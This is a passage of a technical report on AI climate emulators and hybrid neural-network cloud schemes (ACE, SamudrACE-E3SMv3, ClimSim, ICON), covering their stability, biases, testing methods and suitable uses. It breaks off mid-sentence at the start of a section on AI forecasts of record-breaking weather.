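The pilot builds on ACE, the Ai2 Climate Emulator, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. ACE divides the globe into cells of one degree, about 110 km across at the equator, and the air above each cell into eight layers. The list of inputs and outputs that McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, give for a recent version shows what happens in one six-hour step:

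1. The program takes the current state of the atmosphere: temperature, total water and two wind components in each layer, plus the pressure and temperature at the surface. That makes 34 numbers for each of 64,800 cells.
2. It adds conditions from outside the atmosphere, namely sunlight, carbon dioxide, terrain, and the temperature and ice cover of the sea.
3. A neural network computes the state six hours later. It also outputs quantities such as rainfall, which do not feed into the next step.
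4. Fixed formulas correct the result, for example by removing negative humidity and balancing the global budgets of dry air and moisture. The corrected state becomes the input for the next step.

In symbols, if $x_n$ is the state after $n$ steps and $a_n$ the outside conditions, the emulator computes

$$x_{n+1} = F(x_n, a_n)$$

over and over. A simulated year takes 1,460 steps, and 400 years take 584,000.

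Suppose each step makes the air 0.001 °C too warm, and a fraction $r$ of any existing error survives to the next step. After $n$ steps the error is

$$e_n = 0.001 \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.99, the error levels off at 0.1 °C. If $r$ is 1, the errors add up and reach about 1.5 °C within a year. If $r$ is even slightly above 1, the error grows exponentially and the run soon produces nonsense. In the real climate, a warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which keeps $r$ below 1. A physics model has this effect in its equations, while a network has to learn it from examples.

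Developers mostly train these networks on forecasts of a few days at most, which reveal little about $r$. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, that a smaller short-range error does not guarantee a smaller error in the long-run climate. The ACE team therefore runs simulations of several years during training and keeps the version of the network whose climate is closest to the reference. The test of a long run is whether its averages, variability and extremes match those of the model the network copies, not whether it gets the weather right on a given day.

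### From atmosphere to coupled system

ACE takes sea surface temperature as given, so on its own it cannot produce El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that arises when ocean and atmosphere influence each other. *SamudrACE* (2025) joined ACE to Samudra, an emulator of the full-depth ocean, and produced stable runs lasting centuries. It emulates a climate model from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Ai2 and four national laboratories have since built a version for E3SM. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes this version and reports tests of it.

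The team started from a 500-year run of E3SM version 3 in a pre-industrial climate, with greenhouse gases and other outside influences held fixed. It set aside the first 400 years for the final test. It then reran the model from year 401 for 105 years, saving the atmosphere every six hours and the ocean and sea ice as five-day averages. It used 90 of those years for training, five for checks during training, and ten as a further test set.

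The team first trained each emulator alone, using boundary conditions from E3SM itself, so neither was exposed to the other's errors. It then connected the two and trained them together on 20-day stretches. Every five days, the atmosphere emulator passes average heat flows, rain and wind stress to the ocean emulator, which returns sea temperature and ice cover.

The main change from the first SamudrACE is randomness. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of all plausible outcomes, which smooths away storms and other sharp features. The new atmosphere emulator takes in random noise, so it produces a different plausible outcome each time. In training it makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of each true value $y$, and a large part of its penalty is

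$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|.$$

Suppose 10 mm of rain fell. Two forecasts of 8 mm receive a penalty of 2, but forecasts of 8 mm and 12 mm receive none. Too much spread also raises the penalty, because both forecasts are then often far too high or both far too low. Over many cases, a network whose spread matches the real uncertainty receives the lowest average penalty. The ocean emulator has no noise of its own and gets its variability from the atmosphere above it.

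The coupled emulator simulates 1,105 years a day on one graphics processor, whereas E3SM simulated about 28 on 105 nodes of a computing cluster. A 400-year run therefore takes about nine hours instead of two weeks. But the emulator has only eight atmospheric layers and far fewer variables than E3SM, so it doesn't help users who need a variable it leaves out. Beucler and colleagues attribute much of the speed of AI models to reductions like these and to longer time steps.

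### What 400 years of output revealed

The emulator ran for 505 years without drifting, and Wu and colleagues compared the last 400 with the 400 years of E3SM output they had set aside. On average, its surface temperatures differed from E3SM's by 0.62 °C and its rainfall by 0.19 mm a day (root-mean-square differences across the map). E3SM itself differs from observations by 1.13 °C and 1.04 mm a day, so the emulator adds a fairly small error to E3SM's larger one. However, the rainfall observations date from 1985 to 2014, so part of E3SM's rainfall difference may be real change since pre-industrial times. Agreement with E3SM also does not show that the emulator matches the real climate.

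The emulator's daily rainfall matched E3SM's to within a few percent up to the 99.99th percentile, roughly the wettest day in 27 years at a given place. Over the continental United States, the match extended to the rarest events in the record. But over the tropical ocean, the emulator produced too few days with more than 150 mm of rain and none much above 230 mm, while E3SM exceeded 300 mm. This shortfall was the same even in the years that overlapped with the training data. Wu and colleagues suggest giving rare events more weight in training.

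The team also trained a deterministic version without the noise. Both versions vary less than E3SM, but the one with noise comes closer.

| Measure of variability | E3SM | With noise | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly sea temperature off the US East Coast (standard deviation) | 1.27 °C | 0.74 °C | 0.55 °C |
| Ice cover near the Arctic ice edge, relative to E3SM | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Ice cover near the Antarctic ice edge, relative to E3SM | 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

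An ensemble with too little variability makes unusual conditions look rarer than they are. A shipping planner who used this emulator to estimate the range of Arctic ice cover would prepare for too narrow a range.

Wu and colleagues trained two deterministic and two noisy versions of the emulator from different random starting points. One deterministic version produced a nearly regular El Niño about every three years and lost almost all variation on timescales longer than four years. Checking only averages could have missed this failure, because the version scored as well as the other deterministic one on average temperature (0.66 °C against 0.67 °C) and rainfall (0.37 mm against 0.41 mm). Both noisy versions produced an irregular El Niño, though the main one had up to 50% too little variation at periods of about 1.5 to 2 years. With only two versions of each kind tested, the noise may reduce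 the risk of this failure without removing it.

The worst regional error appeared only after coupling. In the seas between Greenland and northern Norway, the ocean emulator's sea temperature error was 0.15 °C when it ran alone and 2.1 °C in the coupled system. When E3SM supplies the atmosphere, its data keep correcting a misplaced ice edge, but when the emulator supplies it, the misplaced edge changes the heat flows, which push the edge further out of place. The training data probably made this worse, because the team took ice cover from E3SM's atmosphere files and sea temperature from its ocean files, and the two disagree most at the ice edge. A good provenance record would help later users trace such an error.

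Testing the parts separately is thus a poor guide to how they will behave together, and a different experiment supports this. In *ACE2-NEMO*, Antonio, Strommen and colleagues (2026) connected an existing version of ACE to a physics model of the ocean without retraining either. The combined model ran stably for at least a century with realistic averages, but only after they corrected the exchange of fresh water. Without that correction, the sea level fell by about a meter a year. El Niño was extremely weak, apparently because the emulated winds and heat flows responded wrongly to sea temperature. After 1980, the simulated sea surface cooled because ACE exaggerated a decline in the sunlight reaching it.

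Training the components together, as Wu and colleagues did, seems to help with El Niño, but it cannot help with climate change. Carbon dioxide stays constant in E3SM's pre-industrial run, so a network trained on that run cannot learn how the climate responds when it changes. The emulator has passed a demanding test in one unchanging climate. The next step, according to E3SM (2026), is to extend it to historical runs, in which greenhouse gases and other influences change.

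### Carbon dioxide and sea temperature

Adding runs with rising carbon dioxide to the training data is the obvious remedy, but earlier versions of ACE show why it may not be enough. In ordinary climate simulations, as in recent history, the sea warms as carbon dioxide rises. Suppose the air temperature $T$ depends on sea temperature $S$ and carbon dioxide $C$ as

$$T = \alpha S + \beta C,$$

and that in the training data $C$ is always proportional to $S$, so that $C = kS$. Then $T = (\alpha + \beta k)S$, and the data determine only the sum $\alpha + \beta k$. A network could assign the whole effect to the sea, the whole effect to carbon dioxide, or any mixture, and fit the data equally well. The mixture starts to matter when someone changes $S$ without $C$.

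Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, using emulators of SHiELD, a NOAA atmosphere model. The older emulators were trained either on recent history or on climates that had fully adjusted to one, two or four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. They did well on cases similar to their training data and failed on others.

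| Test | SHiELD | Older emulators | Retrained emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical sea temperatures, carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level | Air warms along with the sea | Only about 0.3 °C of warming from 1980 to 2020 | Close match |
| Sea 4 °C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | Warming over sea and land | Slight warming over sea, cooling over land | Typical error of 0.22 °C |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled | Stratosphere cools over about 60 days, lower air warms slowly | Stratosphere adjusts in under 15 days, lower air in about 90 | Close match |

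The retrained emulator learned from a new kind of simulation. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, raising the sea temperature by 1 °C a year in every run. Every 30 days they reset carbon dioxide to

$$X = 2^{n} X_0,$$

with $n$ drawn at random between −2 and 2, and $X_0$ equal to one, two or four times the recent level. Carbon dioxide therefore jumped between a quarter and sixteen times its recent level, whatever the sea was doing. No such climate will ever exist, but these runs break the link between the two causes, and a network can then learn their separate effects.

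The team also ran *ablations*, which leave out one ingredient at a time to see which ones matter. They trained emulators with every combination of including or omitting the random runs and a constraint on energy, using two random starting points for each combination, for eight emulators in total. Every emulator trained on 90 years of data, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences. The random runs mattered most by far. Without them, even the improved architecture put the climate into the wrong final state ten years after carbon dioxide quadrupled.

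This is encouraging, because 45 years is a modest amount of extra simulation. But the retrained emulator copies SHiELD, not E3SM, has a simplified ocean without currents, and repeats the same sea ice cycle every year. It also omits methane and aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. Researchers cannot simply set the sea temperature in a fully coupled emulator, and Clark and colleagues leave open whether its ocean and ice components will also need special training runs.

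Emulators that learn from observations cannot use this remedy, because observations cover only one history of the Earth. Ai2 released ACE2.5-ERA5 in November 2026, having trained it on ERA5, a dataset that combines observations with a weather model. McGibbon and colleagues used it to rerun the period since 1940 with the observed sea temperatures but with carbon dioxide held at its 1940 level. The warming between 1980 and 2019 fell by about half, which is unrealistically large because the warmer sea should have warmed the land anyway. They conclude that the network uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut.

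To address this problem, Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for AI climate models. Users must be able to vary each outside influence independently, and developers must stress-test the model in conditions unlike those in its training data. SamudrACE-E3SMv3 does not yet meet the first requirement, and few emulators have been stress-tested extensively in such conditions.

### What a conservation constraint can fix

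A neural network, unlike a physics model, has no built-in conservation laws, so an emulator may create or destroy energy, as the older version did when carbon dioxide quadrupled. The constraint that Clark and colleagues tested repairs the global total after every step. It compares the energy that entered the atmosphere with the energy the atmosphere gained, then shifts the temperature everywhere by

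$$\delta T = \frac{\Delta t\,(F + H) - \Delta E}{C_a}.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is six hours, $F$ is the average net flow of energy into the atmosphere, $\Delta E$ is the emulator's change in atmospheric energy, and $C_a$ is roughly the heat capacity of the air above a square meter, about 10 million joules per degree. $H$ accounts for a small imbalance in the physics model itself (1.13 watts per square meter in SHiELD and 0.09 in E3SM), so the emulator conserves energy only as well as the model it copies.

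Small imbalances add up over many steps. An error of one watt per square meter changes the temperature by only about 0.002 °C in six hours, but if nothing offset it, the change would reach 3 °C in a year.

The constraint has two weaknesses. It assumes the emulator's own energy flows are correct, so if the network computes too much incoming sunlight, the correction will warm the air to match. It also spreads the adjustment evenly over the globe, so it does nothing if the emulator overheats the tropics and overcools the poles by the same amount of energy, because the total still balances. In the ablations, the constraint improved emulators that lacked the random runs but did not fully correct them. Emulators that had the random runs came close to conserving energy without the constraint.

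A constraint can create an error. When carbon dioxide quadrupled, the older emulator moistened the air far too quickly. A similar correction for water then closed the moisture budget perfectly by cutting global rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the drop in physics models. A closed budget is useful, and Clark and colleagues value it for making results easier to interpret, but it is weak evidence that the individual flows are correct.

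### The shift in year 506

Clark and colleagues also ran their best emulator for 1,000 years in each of four climates, with one, two, three and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. Three runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, the north–south wind in the stratosphere fluctuated, and within a year the water there dropped almost to zero. The air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years, though nothing outside the atmosphere had changed. The main cause remains unknown, but the ablations suggest that it was neither the random runs nor the energy constraint.

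Other versions have been more stable. The older emulator was stable for 1,000 years in all four climates, and McGibbon and colleagues report the same for all four trained copies of ACE2.5-ERA5 under conditions that repeat each year. The newer emulator is better on most other tests, so a developer may have to trade realism against stability, or at least test for both.

Even a single shift in about 3,500 simulated years matters, because emulators are valued for their ability to produce very large ensembles. If the chance of a shift is the same every year, a laboratory that runs 1,000 simulations of 100 years each should expect about 29 shifts, although a single observed event is consistent with anything from 1 to 160. Twenty-nine faulty runs would hardly affect the ensemble's average, but they would make up much of its hottest 3%, where an analyst looks for rare and dangerous outcomes.

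An automatic check could stop any run in which stratospheric water leaves its normal range, and the laboratory could rerun it with little computing. The check would catch a repeat of this failure but not necessarily a different one. SamudrACE-E3SMv3 contains a closely related version of the same atmosphere emulator, and its test ended after 505 simulated years.

### Seasons as a stand-in for a changed climate

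Developers can test an emulator's stability with long runs in a fixed climate. Testing its robustness to a new climate usually requires extra physics simulations, and most studies cover only a few scenarios. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using existing data instead of new simulations, by training a network on one season and testing it on the others. The laws of physics are the same in January and July, so a network that has captured them should work in both.

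They first checked whether differences between seasons can stand in for changes over decades. They trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, pressure and moisture. In one test, the networks trained on the cooler season and were tested on the warmer one. In the other, they trained on 1979–1988 and were tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, networks with smaller errors across seasons also tended to have smaller errors across decades. The relationship did not hold where the climate had changed too little to separate good networks from bad ones.

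They then applied the test to seven network designs, using simulations from a version of E3SM with a detailed cloud model inside it. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they measured robustness as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{error on season } j \text{ after training on season } i}{\text{error on season } j \text{ after training on season } j}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the change of season did no harm. Across 336 trained networks, the ratio generally rose as the two seasons became less alike, for every design and region.

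Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator approximates the physics well enough to work beyond its training data. This conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because they tested only networks that replace small-scale processes inside a physics model. They did not test ACE. Because the training data for an emulator trained on whole years includes every season, applying their method to ACE would require retraining it with a season left out. That would show how well the design generalizes but would not measure the released version's error in a warmer world.

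The study also suggests a different remedy, which is to build physical structure into the network. A simple physics formula for radiation, with only 38 adjustable numbers, was the most robust model but also the least accurate on familiar data. A set of small networks, with separate ones for clear and cloudy skies, was more robust than the ordinary networks and more accurate than the formula. This approach is compatible with that of Clark and colleagues, who improved generalization with more varied data. Varied data help only with changes that somebody thought to simulate, so physical structure may matter more for other changes.

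### A checklist for emulator developers

The emulators have done well in tests but have not yet been used much. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 papers that had cited the main ACE2 paper by June 2026. Only two used the emulator to learn something new about the climate, one on how tropical cyclones form and one on very extreme rainfall and temperature. More than half merely mentioned it.

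They argue that developers tend to compete on benchmarks while climate scientists start from a question, and they offer a checklist to bring the two together. The checklist is based on *adequacy for purpose*, which is much the same as validation for a stated use. SamudrACE-E3SMv3 satisfies some of the checklist's five items better than others.

| Checklist item | SamudrACE-E3SMv3 |
|---|---|
| Start from a scientific task | General aims, such as large ensembles, with no single question |
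| Evaluate for that purpose | 400 independent years, covering variability and extremes, but in one climate |
| Show added value for the application | About 40 times faster than E3SM, with no new finding about the climate yet |
| State assumptions, uncertainties and when not to trust it | Discloses the rainfall cap, ice-edge error and fixed climate, but gives no error bar for a particular result |
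| Make it open and reproducible | Public training data, code and trained network |

The item on trust is probably the most useful for safety, because developers answer it by listing the conditions under which nobody should rely on the emulator. The checklist has no pass marks and requires no outside reviewer, so a careless developer could tick every box. It would work better as the outline of a report that somebody else checks.

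Schmidt and colleagues doubt that emulators can project future climates at all, because emulators do not explicitly represent feedbacks such as the extra warming when bright ice melts. The results from Clark and colleagues weaken that objection for the atmosphere's response to carbon dioxide, but not for the ice feedback, because their emulator takes ice as an input instead of predicting it.

### Which uses the evidence supports

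The case for using SamudrACE-E3SMv3 is strongest for studying natural variability in E3SM's pre-industrial climate. In E3SM, the strength of El Niño variation differs by a factor of about four between 40-year periods, so a short run is a poor guide to it. SamudrACE-E3SMv3 can simulate thousands of years, and the relative size of its variation between periods is similar to E3SM's. Users would still need to allow for the emulator's weak variation on short timescales.

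Scientists can also reasonably use the emulator for screening, trying an idea in an afternoon and running E3SM only if the result looks interesting. The E3SM run would expose a false lead, wasting some computing time, but a real effect that the emulator missed might go unnoticed. The retrained SHiELD emulator suits idealized carbon dioxide experiments within the range of its training data, with occasional runs of the physics-based model as a check.

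The evidence does not yet support using SamudrACE-E3SMv3 to project warming, to set design standards for extreme tropical rain or to plan shipping near the ice edge. The spread of an ACE ensemble also should not be read as the uncertainty of the climate, because error bars that are reliable for next week can be misleading for the next decade. In ACE2.5-ERA5, the spread matches the forecast error to within 4% from the third day of a weather forecast, but McGibbon and colleagues found that it understates how much global temperature varies from year to year.

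The uses that motivate E3SM's plan, such as managing reservoirs and preparing the grid for a hard winter, also require testing the system's predictions against many past years. Each test would start the system from the observed state of the ocean, land and ice and compare its prediction with what happened next. The 400-year comparison did not attempt this. E3SM also leaves direct contact with utilities and other decision-makers to more applied projects, so the emulator's output needs to include a description of its limits. Otherwise, planners who get the output through those projects will not know about the missing downpours.

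The physics model is still necessary. It supplies the emulators' training data, and researchers found most of the failures described here by comparing an emulator with it. The administration's proposed cut to Earth system modeling would therefore weaken the main way to check the emulators.

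## Neural networks running inside a physics simulation

E3SM's plan for the next decade also includes using AI inside the physics model. Unlike an emulator, a hybrid model of the atmosphere still uses physics equations for large-scale winds. A neural network calculates a part that climate models have always had to approximate, usually clouds. The physics equations can correct the network's mistakes or amplify them, and developers sometimes cannot tell which until the model has run for years of simulated time.

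### Why climate models approximate clouds

Climate models typically divide the atmosphere into columns 80 to 200 km wide. Most thunderstorms are far smaller, so the model's equations cannot produce them. According to *ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), simulating clouds accurately requires columns 100 m wide or less, which would take about a million times more computing power. Modelers therefore use a *parameterization*, a set of formulas that estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes from a column's average temperature, humidity and wind. The formulas are based partly on rules of thumb, and their errors can grow into errors in the projected climate.

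The department also has a more detailed version of its model, E3SM-MMF, which runs a small cloud simulation inside every column. The inner simulation covers a two-dimensional slice of air, takes time steps of a few seconds, and passes its average effect back to the column. Models of this type can require 100 to 10,000 times as much computing as conventional ones. A network that reproduced the average effect could supply much of the detail with far less computing.

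The ClimSim dataset provides the training examples. Yu and colleagues ran E3SM-MMF for ten simulated years and, every 20 simulated minutes, saved the state of each column before and after the cloud calculation. The run used 21,600 columns and produced 5.7 billion examples. A coarse version has 100 million examples from 384 columns, each more than 1,000 km across.

### One time step of a hybrid model

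Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, replaced the cloud simulation in the coarse version of E3SM-MMF with a network. Each 20-minute step of such a model goes roughly as follows:

1. The physics code moves air, heat and water between columns.
2. The program gives the network the state of each column: temperature, humidity, cloud and wind at 60 heights, plus conditions such as sunlight and the heat rising from the surface.
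3. The network returns the rates at which small-scale processes change the temperature, water and wind at each height. It also returns the rain, snow and radiation that reach the surface.
4. The program multiplies the rates by 20 minutes and adds the result to the column. The land model receives the rain, snow and radiation.

If $s_n$ is the state that the network receives at step $n$, $N$ the network and $P$ the rest of the model, then

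$$s_{n+1} = P\big(s_n + \Delta t\, N(s_n)\big).$$

The network's output becomes part of $s_{n+1}$, which is the network's next input. If the network makes one column too moist, the wind carries the extra moisture into neighboring columns, where it also changes the network's inputs. Some designs also give the network its own outputs from the previous two steps, which creates a second, more direct loop.

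### Offline and online testing

In *offline testing*, developers give the network stored states from the physics simulation and compare its answers with the stored ones, so the network's errors don't affect its later inputs. In *online testing*, the network runs inside the physics model, and developers compare the resulting climate with that of the physics simulation.

The usual offline score is

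$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is a true rate of change, $\hat{y}$ the network's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Some of the errors that matter most online barely change this score. Suppose a network's random errors are half as large as the natural spread of the true rates, and it has a constant bias of one-twentieth of that spread. Its $R^2$ is $1 - 0.5^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.7475$, and removing the bias would raise it only to 0.75. Over $n$ steps, independent random errors partly cancel and add up to about $0.5\sqrt{n}$, while the bias adds up to $0.05n$. The accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated random error after 100 steps, or 33 hours, and is 16 times larger after a year, which has 26,280 steps. The atmosphere damps many errors, so these figures are only illustrative.

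A single impossible value in one column can crash a simulation but barely affects an average over millions of examples. As with emulators, accumulated errors can also push the model into states missing from the stored data.

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of performance in ICON, a German climate model. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data to replace ICON's calculation of how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form. They then ran each hybrid model until it became unstable or had simulated ten years.

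| Training examples | Adjustable numbers in the network | Offline $R^2$ | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | At least 10 years |

They conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, since score and stability mostly rise together and offline tests would have eliminated the worst networks. But the network that scored 0.713 ran longer than the one that scored 0.722, and no one could have predicted a failure after six years from a score of 0.733.

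### The five-year run of 2024

Earlier attempts to completely replace the inner cloud simulation in models with real continents had gone badly. *Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties* (Behrens, Beucler and colleagues, 2024) found that hybrid runs crashed within days, even with the best groups of networks.

Hu and colleagues had similar trouble at first. All their simplest networks crashed within three months. A more capable design called a U-Net, which combines fine and coarse views of the column, completed the first year, but its typical temperature error grew to more than 10 °C. The simulation had filled with impossible clouds, including liquid water high in the tropical atmosphere, where it is far too cold. The training data contained no such clouds, and the network failed to remove them.

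The team then added two rules. The first splits cloud water into liquid and ice according to temperature, with only ice below −20 °C and only liquid above 0 °C. The second deletes all cloud above the tropopause, the stable layer that stops most storms from rising further. The offline scores stayed much the same overall, while the online temperature error leveled off at about 2 °C.

With these rules the hybrid ran for five simulated years, and stopped only because the computing cluster limited jobs to 24 hours. Its five-year average temperature differed from E3SM-MMF's by about 1 °C, and its average rainfall by 0.96 mm a day. The lower atmosphere in the tropics was too dry and had too little cloud, an error that appeared within days and lasted for years. The hybrid also produced too little rain just north of the equator and none of the rarest downpours. It was still the first hybrid of its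 kind to run stably for several years while the network handled the full exchange with the rest of the model.

### Ninety hybrid models from a competition

In 2024 the ClimSim team set the offline problem as a contest with $50,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. About 700 teams entered, and hundreds beat the U-Net's $R^2$. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the winners' ideas also worked online.

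The researchers compared the U-Net with designs adapted from those of the top five teams. ConvNeXt uses convolutions, which combine information from nearby heights. The Pure ResLSTM and the Encoder-Decoder LSTM process the column one height after another. The Squeezeformer and the Pao Model also use attention, which can link any two heights directly. The researchers trained each of the six designs in five configurations, with three random *seeds*, or starting points, for each. They ran the resulting 90 networks inside the coarse E3SM-MMF for up to five years.

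| Configuration | Change from the standard one | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | ConvNeXt drifted |
| Confidence loss | Network also predicts its own error | One Pao Model crashed in year 4, one Encoder-Decoder LSTM had a lasting large temperature error |
| Difference loss | Extra penalty for errors in the contrast between adjacent heights | One Pure ResLSTM crashed in year 5 |
| Multiple representations | Same inputs, scaled in three ways | Every U-Net, ConvNeXt and Pao Model drifted badly or crashed, one Squeezeformer crashed within 100 days |
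| Expanded inputs | Adds the network's recent outputs, large-scale air movements and latitude | Squeezeformers crashed within ten days, two of three Pao Models did not finish |

Most of the other runs were stable and drifted little. Lin and colleagues reasonably call this a milestone, since even one stable run would have been notable a few years earlier.

The failures are hard to predict from offline results. The Squeezeformer had the best offline scores of the six designs, and expanded inputs raised the scores of all six, but the Squeezeformer with expanded inputs failed fastest. ConvNeXt drifted in the standard configuration but had the smallest temperature errors of any design with expanded inputs. Offline scores hardly varied between seeds, so a developer could not have known from those scores alone which Pao Model would crash in its fourth year.

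A drifting run is arguably more dangerous than a crash because it keeps producing maps and averages that somebody may use. A crash wastes computing time, but everybody notices it.

Even the stable runs shared some errors. All six designs produced too little water vapor in the tropics, and nearly all the runs were too warm high above the poles. The offline biases were nearly the same across designs, configurations and seeds, so comparing retrained networks would not reveal them. Lin and colleagues suggest penalizing these biases directly during training.

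### Remedies and their costs

The evidence is clearest for limits on the network's outputs. Sarauer and colleagues found that ICON runs crashed within days unless the program reset negative amounts of water to zero. Ten-year runs also required keeping the predicted rates within the range seen in training. In a typical step, the limits acted on fewer than 0.1% of grid points.

Some limits introduce errors. When Sarauer and colleagues forced every grid cell to conserve water exactly, the simulation stayed stable but put clouds at the wrong heights, because the conventional code conserves water over a whole column rather than in each cell. Hu and colleagues' tropopause rule deletes the few real storm clouds that rise above the tropopause, and their temperature rule does not carry over directly to more advanced cloud schemes. Stability also doesn't guarantee a better model. Sarauer's hybrid took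 three times as long to run as ordinary ICON and simulated 68.5% cloud cover, compared with 64.4% in ordinary ICON and 63.5% in observations.

Another remedy is to train the network over several steps, so that it learns from the consequences of its own errors. The training routine must then calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the state several steps later, tracing the change through the physics code as well as the network. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, was built to allow this, and Beucler and colleagues note that it can train directly on satellite observations of rain. Hu and colleagues describe it as mostly stable but occasionally unstable. Most climate models, including E3SM, consist largely of Fortran code that does not support such calculations, and converting it would be a major project.

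Adding noise to the training inputs takes fewer resources. *Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on ClimSim with random noise added to the inputs, so that it learned to cope with slightly wrong states. The network was then installed in ICON, a different model from the one that produced the data. The noise lowered the offline $R^2$ by up to about 0.2, but the resulting hybrids ran stably for 20 simulated years.

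Choosing the inputs takes little computing but is mostly trial and error. Recent outputs contain useful information about how storms are organized, and expanded inputs partly corrected the competition networks' shortage of extreme rain. But the network is trained on recent values from the physics simulation, and in a hybrid run it receives its own outputs instead. This may be why the extra inputs helped some designs and made others much worse, though Lin and colleagues did not test the inputs separately.

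The last remedy returns control to the physics code. Heuer and colleagues' network predicts its own error as well as the rates of change. The program ranks that predicted error against those from a validation dataset, as a percentile $q$, and gives the network a weight of

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{q - p_0}{p_1 - p_0},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. ICON's conventional storm formulas get the remaining weight, $1 - \lambda$. With $p_0 = 10$ and $p_1 = 60$, the network has full control below the 10th percentile, half at the 35th and none above the 60th.

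Over one year, this mixture had a typical error of 0.39 mm a day in average rainfall by latitude, compared with 0.49 for the conventional formulas and 0.60 for a network alone. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the mixture, because the team had tried many settings and picked the one that best matched these same rainfall observations. ICON also took about twice as long to run with a network attached.

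The confidence estimate has a more serious problem. The network's average weight in ICON was 67%, but it would have been 35% if predicted errors had been distributed as they were in the validation data. Its estimated confidence was thus higher in an unfamiliar model than on the kind of data it had trained on. Conditions in ICON may have been easier to predict, but the error estimate is also a learned output and may fail in the same unfamiliar states as the main prediction. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate detector of unusual inputs might be more reliable in those states.

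As a cruder fallback, Behrens and colleagues left the original cloud simulation running and took the cloud water and ice from it, while the networks supplied the rest. Groups of networks then ran stably for five months, but single networks still failed within days. The hybrid saved no computing because the original simulation ran the whole time.

### What an acceptance test has to include

The acceptance test that a laboratory requires before relying on a hybrid has to run the coupled system, because offline scores did not identify the networks that later failed. The test should use the same host model, grid and settings as the intended use. Both the five-year run and the competition used the coarse grid, and Hu and colleagues expect that a finer one will probably require retraining. All these hybrids also used prescribed sea temperatures, which help hold the lower atmosphere near a realistic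 state. Connecting an ocean model would remove that support, so the hybrid would then need a new test.

The test also has to last as long as the intended use. In ICON, a one-year test would have passed three networks that failed before year ten, and a five-year test would have passed one of them. Lin and colleagues judged the expanded-input runs after four years because a memory fault stopped most of them in the fifth, and they doubt that this affects their conclusions. But one of their other networks crashed midway through its fifth year, so some of the runs that completed four years might also have crashed if they had continued.

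Hybrids, like emulators, are attractive mainly for large ensembles, where a few full-length tests take little computing time compared with a hundred runs. For a single simulation, a test as long as the run itself would be pointless, and the laboratory can only monitor the run as it goes.

Testing several seeds shows whether a training method works reliably or one network was lucky. By the same calculation as for GridFM's scenarios, at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 63% after three runs without a failure, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. The three seeds in the competition study were enough to show that results depend on the seed, but far too few to certify a design. A laboratory that will use only one trained network can reasonably put more of its effort into testing that network from several starting states. It would need to test again after any retraining,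 since a new seed can turn a stable model into an unstable one.

The test needs a pass mark for drift as well as for crashes. Hu and colleagues ran E3SM-MMF several times from the same starting point and used the differences between runs, which come from chaos alone, as the smallest error a hybrid could be expected to reach. A laboratory could set the pass mark for each quantity of interest as a multiple of that difference. It should also record how often the output limits take effect, because a rising count would be an early sign that the simulation is moving outside the conditions in the network's training data.

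Such tests are practical on the coarse grid. Lin and colleagues used about 4,500 graphics processor hours to train their 90 networks and about 3,800 to run them online, or roughly 50 and 43 hours per network. The full ClimSim grid has 56 times as many columns, so the tests would take much more computing time there.

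## AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Extreme weather causes most power outages, so energy planners depend most on forecasts of the rarest events. A utility is prepared for an ordinary hot week, but a record-breaking heat wave can push demand and equipment temperatures past what its engineers planned for. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, which include no heat wave that hot at that location. Until 2026, most evidence on how these models handle unprecedented weather came from case studies of single events, which are hard to generalize from.

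### A quarter of a million records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran a global test. They took all the land outside Antarctica in ERA5, or 244,450 grid cells. For each cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, they found the most extreme value between 1979 and 2017, the AI models' training period. For heat, the threshold is

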